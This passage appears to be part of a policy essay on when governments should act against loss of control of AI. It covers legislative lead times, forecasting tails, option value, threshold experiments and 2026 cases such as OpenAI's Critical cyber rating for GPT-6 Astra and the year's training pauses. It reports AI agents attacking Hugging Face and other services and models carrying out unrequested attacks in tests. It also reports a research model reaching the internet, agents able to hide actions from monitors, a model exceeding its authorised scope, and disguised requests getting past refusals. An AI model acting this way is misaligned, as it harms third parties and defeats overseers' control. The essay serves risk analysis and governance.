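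Illinois was quicker. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits are required a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From that first date, large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*.

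Counting from the signature leaves out the legislature's work, but counting from the bill's introduction would be worse. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* records that SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. Senators later replaced the whole text with the AI law and passed it on 21 May 2026. Counting from the introduction would give almost three years, but the bill had nothing to do with AI for much of that time.

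The nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closest of the four to what Colbourn wants. Talks broke down in 1983 and resumed in 1985, and the two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987. Inspectors began work only seven months later, so most of the lead time went into reaching agreement. A ban on superintelligence would need more than two countries, but they might agree faster if their governments were more frightened.

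Emergency measures can be far quicker, as the British law shows. But officials had already drafted much of that law as a bill for an influenza pandemic, and the government was responding to deaths that everyone could see. A government that waits for a visible AI catastrophe could be too late even if it acts in six days.

If a government accepts a 25% chance of being too late in the invented forecast, the deadline is mid-2028 with the Illinois lead time, September 2024 with the EU's and May 2023 with the treaty's. The choice of lead time moves the deadline by five years, almost as much as the choice between accepting a 10% and a 50% chance of being too late. The deadline should be based on the lead time of a measure strong enough to prevent the loss of control. Using Illinois's lead time, the shortest of the three, would be misleading because the audits under SB 315 will check whether developers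 comply with the law but won't stop a dangerous training run.

A measure may also never take effect. In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which covered discrimination in decisions about people. It was due to take effect in June 2026, but legislators replaced it with a narrower law in May, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Illinois's audits are also somewhat uncertain. A bill in Congress would bar states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors now proposes to let stronger state laws stand.

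Suppose a law has a one-in-five chance of never taking effect, and that without it the point of no return will eventually come. The government's chance of failure is then at least 20%, however early it starts. A government that will accept at most a 10% chance of failure therefore needs a second measure as well as an early start.

### Objections to using the early tail

The early tail is the part of a forecast with the least evidence behind it. Engineers in Europe grade concrete by the strength that only 5% of it is expected to fall below, and they can crush as many samples as they need to find that strength. Nobody has a sample of AI systems that escaped control, so a 10% date for AI mostly reflects how much room a forecaster leaves for surprises, which varies widely from person to person. Colbourn gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 alone. In *I don't think the probability of AGI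 this year is above 10%*, a discussion of his post, one reader put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at "much less than 1 in 10,000".

Forecasters with similar views can agree more closely about the early tail than about the median. In August the three AI Futures Project forecasters gave 10% dates for the automated coder within five months of each other, while their medians were more than two years apart. This agreement is weak evidence that they knew the tail better, because no forecast date can fall before the day of the forecast, so the early dates of people who expect fast progress bunch together just after it.

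Ignoring the tail would be worse than estimating it badly, because it means treating the chance as zero. Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, imagines a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She can't carry on as if it will stay quiet just because the experts say it might. A planner who doubts the 10% could repeat the calculation with 3% and with 20% to see whether the decision changes. Colbourn did something similar in 2022, when a reader pointed out that a published estimate of "more than 10%" covered 14 years, not ten. He converted it to 6% or 7% over ten years and said that this would hardly change what he did.

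Early dates also tend to pass without incident, as Turchin's 5% date of 2022 did. That doesn't refute a 5% forecast, but the forecaster then has to calculate a new date from the remaining 95%. Five percent of that is 4.75 percentage points, which takes just under four years to accumulate at 1.25 points a year. The new date is therefore in 2026, and a third would follow around 2030.

Each of these dates could apply the rule correctly, but the public would still see a series of false alarms. Ord warns that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. Giving the probability with the date would help, but newspapers may leave it out.

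A more serious problem is that a low enough tolerance always puts the deadline in the past, unless the forecast gives no chance that the point of no return comes before a remedy could take effect. In the invented example, where the remedy takes three years, that chance is 25%, so any tolerance below 25% means the deadline has already passed. People can therefore choose a tolerance to get the deadline they want, such as 5% for a campaigner who wants urgency or 50% for a company that wants delay.

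Governments could guard against this by setting the tolerance before they see the forecast, using risks they already manage as a guide. The Netherlands designed the sea defences of its most populous coast for a storm with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any year. Almost any forecast that takes the danger of AI seriously would put the deadline far in the past under a standard even roughly that strict, so a past deadline can be a real finding rather than an artefact of the calculation. How much a government should sacrifice to start earlier depends on the downsides of doing so, which the rule leaves out.

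The rule also does not identify the best time to act. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Colbourn's post, *AI risk timelines*, argued that a pause would do more good later, once AI had sped up safety research perhaps tenfold. Colbourn asked how anyone could be confident that this speedup would come before the point of no return. A forecast of AGI could not prove either position. But both could support drafting the treaty and training the inspectors now, which would shorten the lead time whenever the pause began.

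### Planning for several dates, or for none

A single deadline, early or late, uses only one point of the forecast. Ord prefers to plan for the whole range. He calculates that one of Kokotajlo's forecasts from before November gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan suited only to the most likely term would leave out almost two thirds of the probability.

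Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, but he suspects that AI safety specialists may already be betting too heavily on one. For example, a book that needs five years to have an effect still keeps 80% of its expected value if transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of coming first. A commenter replied that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because work done for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but work planned for a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. An individual may have to choose, but a government has enough staff to draft emergency powers and conduct long treaty negotiations at the same time.

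Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that the discussion of dates has gone on long enough and that people have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close. In her view, most new forecasts "simply are not decision-relevant" to someone with a strong plan, and a plan that changes with every new model is too fragile. She has seen people abandon projects that would have had their greatest effect in 2029, then lose months looking for quicker ones that turned out to be worse.

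Her argument works well for measures that are useful on almost any forecast and need few resources to start now, such as incident reports or a draft emergency law. It works less well for the indefinite pause she campaigns for. Someone who agreed with the reader's figure of 1 in 10,000 would not think the risk too close, and so would see no reason to stop development now. Elmore does not need a precise date, but she still needs people to believe that the danger is fairly near.

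Some decisions need at least a rough date. A diplomat choosing between a treaty that takes seven years and a weaker agreement that takes one has to consider whether there are seven years left. A campaigner has to persuade the present US administration if they expect the crucial decisions before January 2029, but can work on its successors if they expect them later. Legislators have to write a date into the law, as Illinois's did when they chose 1 January 2028 for the start of audits. In the invented forecast, the point of no return has a 10% chance of coming before that date.

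## Does an irreversible line make early action urgent?

Choosing a deadline takes a forecast, and forecasts of losing control of AI are weak. Some people argue that governments should act soon anyway, because the loss could be permanent. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- There is a line beyond which people would lose control of AI.
- Once AI had crossed it, nobody could undo the crossing.
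- Nobody knows where the line is, and no reliable warning will come first.
- Early action makes a crossing less likely.
- Governments should therefore act before the evidence is complete.

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, makes a similar argument in his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). He believes there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and he wants to pause development now. The 50% is a rough estimate that reflects several unresolved basic disputes about AI, which he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

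A probability reached this way depends on how the open questions combine. If disaster required three independent things to go wrong, each with an even chance, its probability would be one in eight. If any one of them were enough, it would be seven in eight. Irving's conclusion holds in either case, though, because even a one-in-eight chance of everyone dying would justify drastic measures if they worked.

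### Objections to the premises

Some scholars doubt that there is any line to cross. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They also argue that talk of a closing window draws money and attention away from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies. Their search dates from September 2024, so it missed the incidents of 2026, and it left out the blogs and books in which much of the debate takes place. But they are right that writers can slip from saying "if" to saying "when". Even so, a government that doubts the line exists can give it some probability and decide how much early action that probability justifies.

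Others doubt that a crossing would be permanent. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two longstanding critics of environmental catastrophism, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, so the measures needed are less sweeping and closer at hand than people who predict catastrophe suppose. This fits most of what has gone wrong with AI so far, since better computer security would have prevented much of it. The argument is weaker for the worst case, because people learned to manage old risks partly by recovering from accidents, and that experience can't include an accident from which nobody recovered.

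The claim that no warning will come looks doubtful after a summer of alarming incidents. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. That sounds like a warning, but the two critics in Breakthrough Journal saw little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition. Neither reading shows how far away the line is, and if informed people can read the year's best-documented incident in opposite ways, the next one may not settle the matter either, which supports Irving.

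The premise that early action helps is the easiest to dispute, because whether it helps depends on the action. A rushed ban might backfire, as Turchin feared, or one country's restraint might give the lead to a less careful rival. The argument therefore justifies early action only if someone names a specific measure and shows that it would reduce the risk.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

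Barnett, who described how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, recommends that they preserve that power now, whether or not they expect to use it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed why it can be worth giving something up to keep such an option open. They studied choices such as whether to develop wild land. A government that mistakenly leaves the land alone can still build on it later, but it can't restore what it destroys by building.

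Suppose a dam would be worth €60 million but would flood a valley. A survey next year will show whether the valley is worth €100 million or nothing, with equal odds. The valley is worth €50 million on average, so if the government had to decide today, it would do better to build the dam. If it waits for the survey, it can keep the valley if it's worth €100 million. Otherwise it builds the dam a year late and loses €5 million worth of electricity, leaving €55 million. Waiting is therefore worth €77.5 million on average, €17.5 million more than building now. The government doesn't have to be especially cautious to prefer waiting, because the gain comes from being able to act on what the survey shows.

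The calculation fails if the survey never comes, because waiting then brings no benefit and the government might as well choose on today's averages. Barnett and Irving both want early action, but their arguments differ here. Barnett's option to decide later is valuable if governments learn something while they can still act on it, for example that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. Irving expects the important answers to come too late. If he is entirely right, the option is worth little, and governments must make the main decision now. Both may be partly right, because governments could learn a lot about how dangerous AI is without ever locating the line.

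Barnett's measures are meant to be useful even to a government that doubts the danger. He wants governments to:

- find existing stockpiles of AI chips, and require new chips to prove where they are in order to work;
- limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power remotely instead;
- keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections;
- fund research on telling from outside what a chip is doing;
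- make developers report abilities and incidents, perhaps with resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants;
- begin exchanging information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

None of this would stop anyone from training a model. Barnett calls the costs relatively small, but he doesn't put figures on them.

Paul Christiano would go further. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, rules and risk management to brake later, when it matters most. This is also an argument from option value, but it assumes that these measures can't be ready in time unless development slows. Irving wants the pause itself. In Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him, Irving's careful answer to when governments should slow the race is "sometime in the past", and his useful answer is now.

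### A test for waiting another year

A simple comparison helps to choose between these measures. Let q be the chance of crossing the line during the extra year of delay, s the share of that risk which the measure would remove, L the loss if the crossing happens, and C the cost of acting a year sooner. Waiting is worse than acting when

q × s × L > C

The table applies the test to two measures, using invented numbers. The $100 trillion loss is a little less than the world economy produces in a year.

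| | Tracking chips | Pausing development |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing during the year (q) | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the risk removed (s) | 5% | 50% |
| Loss (L) | $100 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss avoided (q × s × L) | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Cost of acting a year sooner (C) | $5 billion | $2 trillion |
| Result | Act now | Wait |

Tracking chips removes little of the risk, but it passes easily because it is cheap. It would pass at any q above 0.1%. The pause removes ten times as much risk but fails, and would pass only if q were above 4%. Christiano's 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years comes to about 5% a year. Someone who accepted that estimate and the column's other figures would favor the pause, while someone who put the risk at 1% a year would not. Both would favor tracking chips, so Barnett's kind of measure can attract people who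 disagree about the danger.

If a measure takes three years to work, q should be the risk in the fourth year from now, because that is the year a government leaves unprotected by starting a year late. If the danger is growing, delay is worse than the risk in the coming year would suggest.

The result also depends on L, a loss that nobody can reliably value in dollars. Human extinction would be a far greater loss than a year's output, and if L is set at $1,000 trillion, the pause passes even when the risk is only 0.4% a year. With a large enough L, almost any restriction passes, however unlikely the danger. The estimate of s then matters most. A measure that does nothing has an s of zero and fails whatever the loss. One that drives development into less careful hands has a negative s, so a larger loss makes it look worse. Supporters of a pause therefore strengthen their case more by showing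 how they would enforce it than by describing the catastrophe in more detail.

The test doesn't account for what a government could learn by waiting. If another year would bring evidence that might change the decision, acting now loses some of the value of that evidence, and C should include this loss. The loss is close to zero for chip tracking, since a government can stop tracking whenever it likes, but it could be large for a pause.

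### Restrictions can be hard to undo as well

The economics of irreversible choices can favour waiting. Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a society that spends heavily on cleaner equipment can't get the money back if the danger proves small, so there is also a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger depends on the numbers in each case.

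Restrictions on AI could also do permanent harm. If a pause delays a cancer drug by three years, lifting it later won't help the patients who have already died. Political harm may last too. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that fear can "harden law into tyranny", as democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Temporary measures often remain after they have served their purpose. Britain, for example, brought back income tax in 1842 for three years and still collects it.

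Even Barnett's modest list has an example. If small buyers can no longer own AI chips, they must rent computing power from a few large companies. Inspectors could watch those companies more easily, but the companies would also gain the kind of influence that Barnett fears could block restraint. Bareis and colleagues worry about the same concentration of power for different reasons. A government could lower the risk by setting an end date for the rule or forcing cloud providers to serve rivals on equal terms.

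Unlike a permanent loss of control over AI, a mistaken restriction can often be reversed. Voters can repeal a bad law, though it may take decades, and researchers can resume paused work. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument for acting early against a danger that would end human control altogether, unless the restriction is itself likely to produce a tyranny nobody can remove. The argument is much weaker when the harms of restricting AI and of not restricting it are both large but recoverable.

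### Thresholds in the laboratory

Early action on AI would need several companies and countries to hold back together, but each would gain by carrying on while the others held back. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) tested a similar problem with climate change in mind. Students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. The players could announce proposals and pledges first, but these were not binding.

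Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. Contributing 15 chips cost a player €6, far less than the €15 at stake, and nearly all of these groups avoided the loss. Not knowing the exact size of the loss made little difference. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Cooperation collapsed in those groups, and almost all of them suffered the loss.

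The payoffs explain why. When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere in a range of 100, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player who contributes it spends €1 and gains 20 cents: 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip pays each player. The ten players together gain €2 from that chip, so the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better by keeping her expensive chips.

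If the range is w chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the person who gives it. This exceeds €1 only when w is below about 16, so the incentive changes at that width. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of such a dividing line. Groups often stayed out of danger when the range was narrow, but almost inevitably crossed the threshold when it was wide. Reducing the uncertainty helped only if it brought the range below the dividing line.

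AI negotiators are in a worse position than the students given the wide range, because nobody can give them any range. The experiments suggest that more evidence of how terrible a loss of control would be might do little for cooperation while nobody knows where the line is. They also suggest why governments might endorse red lines in speeches but do little about them, since each can see that its own restraint would only slightly change the odds of losing control.

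An agreed limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training, would give everyone a known number. It would not restore the students' incentive by itself, because everyone would know that going slightly over the limit brings no catastrophe. Governments would have to attach a penalty large enough to make violations unprofitable, such as losing access to advanced chips.

A game played for a few euros can show how an incentive works, but not how often states would fail. States negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish cheats, and the students could do none of this. Slowing AI development may also require agreement among only a few people. Reed quotes Irving as saying that fewer than ten, including company heads and a few national leaders, could do it if they agreed to. He adds that none of the company heads wants to hear this argument. On the other hand, the students' contributions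 were added together, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. If a single developer can cross the line alone, nine careful ones can't compensate for it. AI developers also hope to gain an advantage over their rivals by continuing, whereas the students only saved their own money.

### The case against announcing a deadline

If people won't cooperate over a line they can't locate, campaigners may be tempted to announce a date instead, as climate campaigners have done. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Journalists and activists turned this into "12 years to save the planet". In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues objected that the science showed no such sudden threshold, and they asked the panel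 to challenge the idea openly. Each fraction of a degree of warming does more harm, so action in 2031 would still be worth taking.

Their objection applies only partly to AI. If there really is a point of no return, action after it is useless, so a deadline would describe something real. But the people who announce a deadline can't know the date, and they may lose their audience when it passes. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, began a 100-month countdown, after which warming would no longer be likely to stay below two degrees. The countdown ended in December 2016 with no visible change, and a second one would have been hard to start.

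A close deadline can also make people give up. Someone who hears that Congress has a year, and knows that it rarely passes a major law in a year, may conclude that nothing can be done. A distant deadline may instead lead people to put off acting.

Approximate dates tend to turn into firm deadlines as people repeat them. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that how humanity acts "over the next year" would have great consequences. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* introduces this as a warning about a point of no return and sets it beside Hinton's "maybe a year". It also reports that Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress from Arizona, replied that regulation "can't wait until 2027", which was then only weeks away. Her urgency may be justified, but neither Wang nor Hinton had said that 2027 would be too late.

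Exaggerated fear can trigger restrictions that better analysis would not support. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call this "hyperanxiety". They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group, experienced in insurance, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They define a "red line event" as one whose expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. Under this definition, whether an event crosses the line depends on its estimated cost, regardless of what the AI can actually do.

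Suppose a regulator will ban a kind of AI if its expected harm exceeds $10 billion a year, and the average estimate so far is $6 billion. Then the estimators panic over one story and put the harm at $50 billion. If this is the fifth story, the average jumps to $14.8 billion and the regulator imposes the ban. If it is the twentieth, the average rises only to $8.2 billion. Carpenter and colleagues likewise find that false alarms are more likely early in the process. They think separating the writers from the estimators would help, because people who didn't invent a story can judge it more calmly.

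The paper analyses estimates of harm, not calendar dates, but a frightening date could distort a decision in the same way. It is less certain that the proposed remedy would work here. It is modelled on a US programme that asks insurers what a particular radioactive car bomb in Atlanta would cost them. Insurers know what buildings and medical care cost, and the programme doesn't mainly ask them how likely the bomb is. For a loss of control over AI, the hard part is estimating the likelihood, and insurers have no past claims to learn from. The paper also warns that analysts who never imagine new catastrophes will make the opposite error and underestimate the total risk.

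Publishing a date might bring the danger closer by encouraging states to pursue powerful AI, which is why reviewers asked Turchin to leave his dates out in 2019. By 2021 he thought this worry no longer applied, because states had already committed to pursuing it and others had published similar predictions. His reply is reasonable for one more academic article but less convincing as a general rule, because a government that is already competing may still spend more or take more risks if it comes to believe that someone will win next year. Announcing the date of a future ban could similarly encourage the stockpiling of chips that Barnett fears.

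Deadlines work well when the date is real and everyone can check it. Programmers repaired old software before 1 January 2000 because they knew exactly when the dates in it would fail. Politicians can also set a target, such as finishing a treaty by a certain summit, without claiming that missing it would be irreversible. If they miss it, they can set another, which is embarrassing but not dishonest. Campaigners who want the pressure of a date could use such targets without giving a date for the point of no return.

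### Commitments triggered by evidence

The main alternative is to rely on capability thresholds, which apply whatever the year. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whose work Carpenter and colleagues discuss, has proposed "if-then" commitments, such as a promise to shut down a model if it shows a certain dangerous ability. Someone who expects that ability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can sign the same promise. If the ability doesn't appear until 2050, the promise will have required almost nothing in the meantime, and no deadline will have been missed.

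Such promises work only if the evidence arrives in time and people accept it, which Irving doubts. If the disputes stay open, a developer can say that the test was inconclusive. One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that development stops at the trigger unless the developer can show that the model is safe. Unresolved disputes would then lead to caution. But proving safety is hard, so a harmless model might be delayed for years.

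The trigger must also come early enough for the response to work. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every four months and the response takes 18 months. The ability will double four and a half times before the response takes effect, so the trigger has to sit at about 1/23 of the dangerous level. A model that far below the dangerous level may look harmless, and a government would find it hard to justify a halt. If officials have already drafted the law, counted the chips and trained the inspectors, the response might take one month, and the trigger could sit at 84% of the dangerous level. But nobody knows what that level is, and measurements of the best models can be several times too high or too low, so a prudent government would set the trigger much lower.

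Legislators can set ordinary deadlines for the preparations without waiting for a trigger, such as requiring a register of large chip clusters by the end of 2027. A trigger is better suited to a halt, which costs far more and is harder to justify without evidence. Someone as worried as Irving would reply that the evidence from AI is already enough to trigger a halt.

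## What happened when red lines were reached

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached the highest danger level for hacking in the company's rulebook. The rulebook set out what OpenAI had to do next, so the case shows how a commitment triggered by evidence works in practice. Anthropic had weakened its best-known commitment of this kind six months earlier. Both companies also stopped some of their work for other reasons during the year. Governments had until the end of December to meet the Global Call's deadline.

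### OpenAI's cyber threshold

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

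High, the level below Critical, was the warning level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so it had six months' notice. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments.

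"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard. A model that fails an easy hacking test almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence. This causes some false alarms, but it allows the response to begin before anyone has proved the danger is real.

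OpenAI immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the rest continue. Whether this satisfied the duty to halt depends on what "specified" means. The company could argue that it had specified stricter controls the same day, although on 18 August it was still putting many of them in place.

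The formal decision came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

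The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and the rollout began on 3 September. Only a small group of testers received the most advanced hacking abilities, and a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

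### Did the threshold work?

Supporters of such thresholds can point out that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and kept the most dangerous abilities from the public. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because the attack on Hugging Face in July had already forced the company to improve its security. But OpenAI linked at least one measure directly to the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools once it had decided that the model might be Critical. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run whatever it covers.

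The release did not break the rule either, because Critical is a capability threshold rather than a prohibition, and OpenAI never promised to withhold a Critical model permanently.

The case against the threshold is that OpenAI made every decision itself. When Astra arrived, OpenAI had not settled what protection a Critical model required, so it wrote the standard and judged its own safeguards against it within the same few weeks. It restarted its largest training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The public had known since 7 August that Astra might be Critical, but OpenAI announced the formal rating and its approval of the safeguards together, two days before the rollout began, which left outsiders very little time to object.

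The safeguards were also imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests that people had disguised to get past its training, up from 59% for Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as programs that scan conversations and stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

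Evidence is mixed on whether Astra attacks systems without being asked. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute ran a different simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. There, an early version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two tests gave the models different opportunities to attack, and Astra's greater skill may explain part of the second result, since a weaker model could try the same attack and fail. Neither test measures how the released product behaves with all its protections on.

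OpenAI's next release suggests that a Critical rating may soon become routine. In late October, the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, which is also Critical in cybersecurity, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra costs a tenth as much per token (a word or part of a word) as Astra, and OpenAI's example of its use is copying invoices into accounting software. Terra has the protections built for Astra, so the release may be safe. But within eight weeks, OpenAI was selling a cheap model for office work at a level that calls for "extreme caution" under its framework. It was still using the April 2025 definition of Critical.

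On balance, the threshold worked better as a warning than as a limit. It led OpenAI to act within a day of an uncertain result, which few laws could do, but it gave nobody outside the company any power to decide whether the response was good enough.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

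Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its rivals raced ahead. If only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the most powerful systems, and the careful one will lose its influence over how the industry behaves. Anyone who believes Anthropic is safer than its rivals has some reason to accept this argument.

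Chris Painter of METR, also speaking to TIME, worried that without a fixed trigger, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new pledge to pause only when comfortably ahead may also never apply in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the original promise, and the leading companies have recently been within a few months of one another.

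The change also makes it harder to forecast when Anthropic is supposed to pause. Under the old policy, forecasters only had to predict when a model would outgrow the company's safeguards. Now they would also have to predict its rivals' progress.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic did pause some of its work later in the year, and so did OpenAI. The table also includes a release that OpenAI shelved.

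| What stopped | Reason | Did a preset line trigger it? | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, in the summer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Partly | Yes, after two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, in September | A research model reached the internet during training | No known line | Yes, on 1 October |
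| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Unclear | No, as of 18 November |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments, in the summer | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | No known line | Yes, after several weeks |
| Anthropic's pre-training of new models | Unrelated to any incident, according to Anthropic | No known line | A delay of six weeks |

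OpenAI gave two reasons for its summer pause, but the attack seems to have mattered more. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the attack, weeks before it had any evidence that Astra might be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and resumed it 11 days after the incident. Before restarting, it had teams of its own agents try to break out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access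 until it had adequate safeguards.

The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone who estimated AI progress from public announcements might have assumed that OpenAI's best models were not improving. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had described a flaw, found in a review earlier in the year, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all such flaws that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

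The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting case because the problem was the model's behaviour. OpenAI's numbered levels measure ability, and a very able model can still do as it is told. However, the framework also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High or Critical, so the cyber threshold may have contributed indirectly by making OpenAI examine the model's behaviour more closely. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. That implies a standard, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model crossed a preset line without knowing the pass mark and when OpenAI set it.

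In August, OpenAI described a much narrower rule that does have a preset trigger. If its monitors find that an agent has probably broken a critical security boundary, they alert the staff responsible. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Obeying the rule causes little disruption because it stops only one activity rather than a whole research programme. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

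Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. People could still repair the damage each time, so stopping afterwards was useful. But a company would need to stop before an accident that nobody could recover from, and the events of 2026 provide little evidence that it would. They do show that developers can stop large training runs for weeks and stay in business.

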